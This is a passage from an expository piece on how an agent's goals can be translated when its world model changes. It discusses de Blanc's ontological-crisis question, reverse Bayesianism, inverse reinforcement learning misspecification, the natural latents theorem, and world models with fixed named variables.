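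People also seldom give up their old descriptions. A physicist who thinks of the air in terms of quantum fields still feels cold and turns up the heating, because the skin and brain still supply the coarse description that the goal needs. Human experience is therefore better evidence about keeping several levels of description than about translating goals from one to another. Arbital suggests that people who find a universe of mere atoms meaningless have lost the connection between these levels, so that a picture of atoms doesn't trigger the desires they have in response to people and landscapes.

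De Blanc recommends finding out how people reinterpret their values. This would be particularly useful for an agent meant to serve human values, since people would want it to reinterpret those values as they would.

### Beliefs, rewards and concepts that carry over

Economists have studied how beliefs should change when someone becomes aware of new possibilities. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) states a rule from Karni and Vierø called reverse Bayesianism. If π₀ and π₁ are a person's probabilities before and after the discovery, then for any two events E and F that they already knew about:

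π₁(E)/π₁(F) = π₀(E)/π₀(F)

Suppose the agent's probabilities for the four old positions are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and it gives the new position 0.2. The old probabilities become 0.32, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.08, so their ratios stay the same. But the agent must know which of the five positions is the new one, and in the corridor this is unclear. The rule also doesn't determine how much the agent should value the new position.

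*Dynamic Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2020) doesn't require the ratios to stay fixed, because an agent that learns of a new possibility can also learn something about the old ones. In their model, an agent has vague placeholders for things it isn't yet aware of, and a discovery replaces some of these with definite propositions. A designer might use placeholders to make an agent cautious about what it hasn't thought of, though the agent would still need a value for each placeholder.

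An agent could instead learn its goal by watching people, but the same ambiguity remains. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that for many standard ways of inferring rewards from behaviour, the inferred reward may lead to the wrong behaviour if the effects of actions change in even one state. Someone who always walks to the right end of the old corridor might value the positions at 0, 0, 0, 1 or at 1, 2, 3, 4. If a locked door then blocks the last position, a person with the first set of values doesn't care where they stand, while a person with the second walks up to the door.

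The most direct progress on de Blanc's question is a theorem about when a concept is certain to have a translation. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two models that make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world and use hidden variables to explain all the dependence between those parts. They prove that a hidden variable in the first model is guaranteed to be a function of the second model's hidden variables if and only if each observable part alone determines it. A variable that meets this condition is a natural latent, the kind of summary that the room of air illustrated.

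If either part alone reveals the variable, the two parts share that information. Everything they share passes through the second model's hidden variables, so those hidden variables must determine it too. Conversely, the second model might use one of the two parts as its hidden variable, and a concept that can't be worked out from that part alone would then have no translation.

Temperature approximately meets the conditions, and Wentworth and Lorell show that small errors in the conditions cause only small errors in the translation. So a quantum model that correctly predicts two well-separated regions of a gas, and explains the dependence between them, must determine the temperature, even if it doesn't describe the gas in terms of atoms. This answers de Blanc's opening example in principle, but the theorem doesn't show how to find temperature inside the new model.

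The corridor is harder because the two models disagree about how many moves it takes to cross, and so about what the agent will observe. Both predict that an agent that has just stepped left from the right end will see that end again after one step right. The theorem can cover "one step from the right end" if the designer ties that concept to observations on which the models agree. It can't cover a position that is one step from the right end and two from the left, because the longer corridor has no such position.

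A designer can also keep a few named variables fixed while the rest of the model changes. *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models* (2026) adds such variables to DreamerV3, the world-model agent from the Atari experiments, and makes the predicted reward depend only on them. In a simple grid world, the variables are the agent's coordinates, x and y. The designer can move the goal by writing a new reward function of x and y, without the agent having to learn a new reward predictor. The latent state can become more detailed without affecting the goal, as long as the model still fills in the coordinates correctly. But if the named variable were "position 1, 2, 3 or 4", none of its values would be correct when the agent stood in the middle of the longer corridor.
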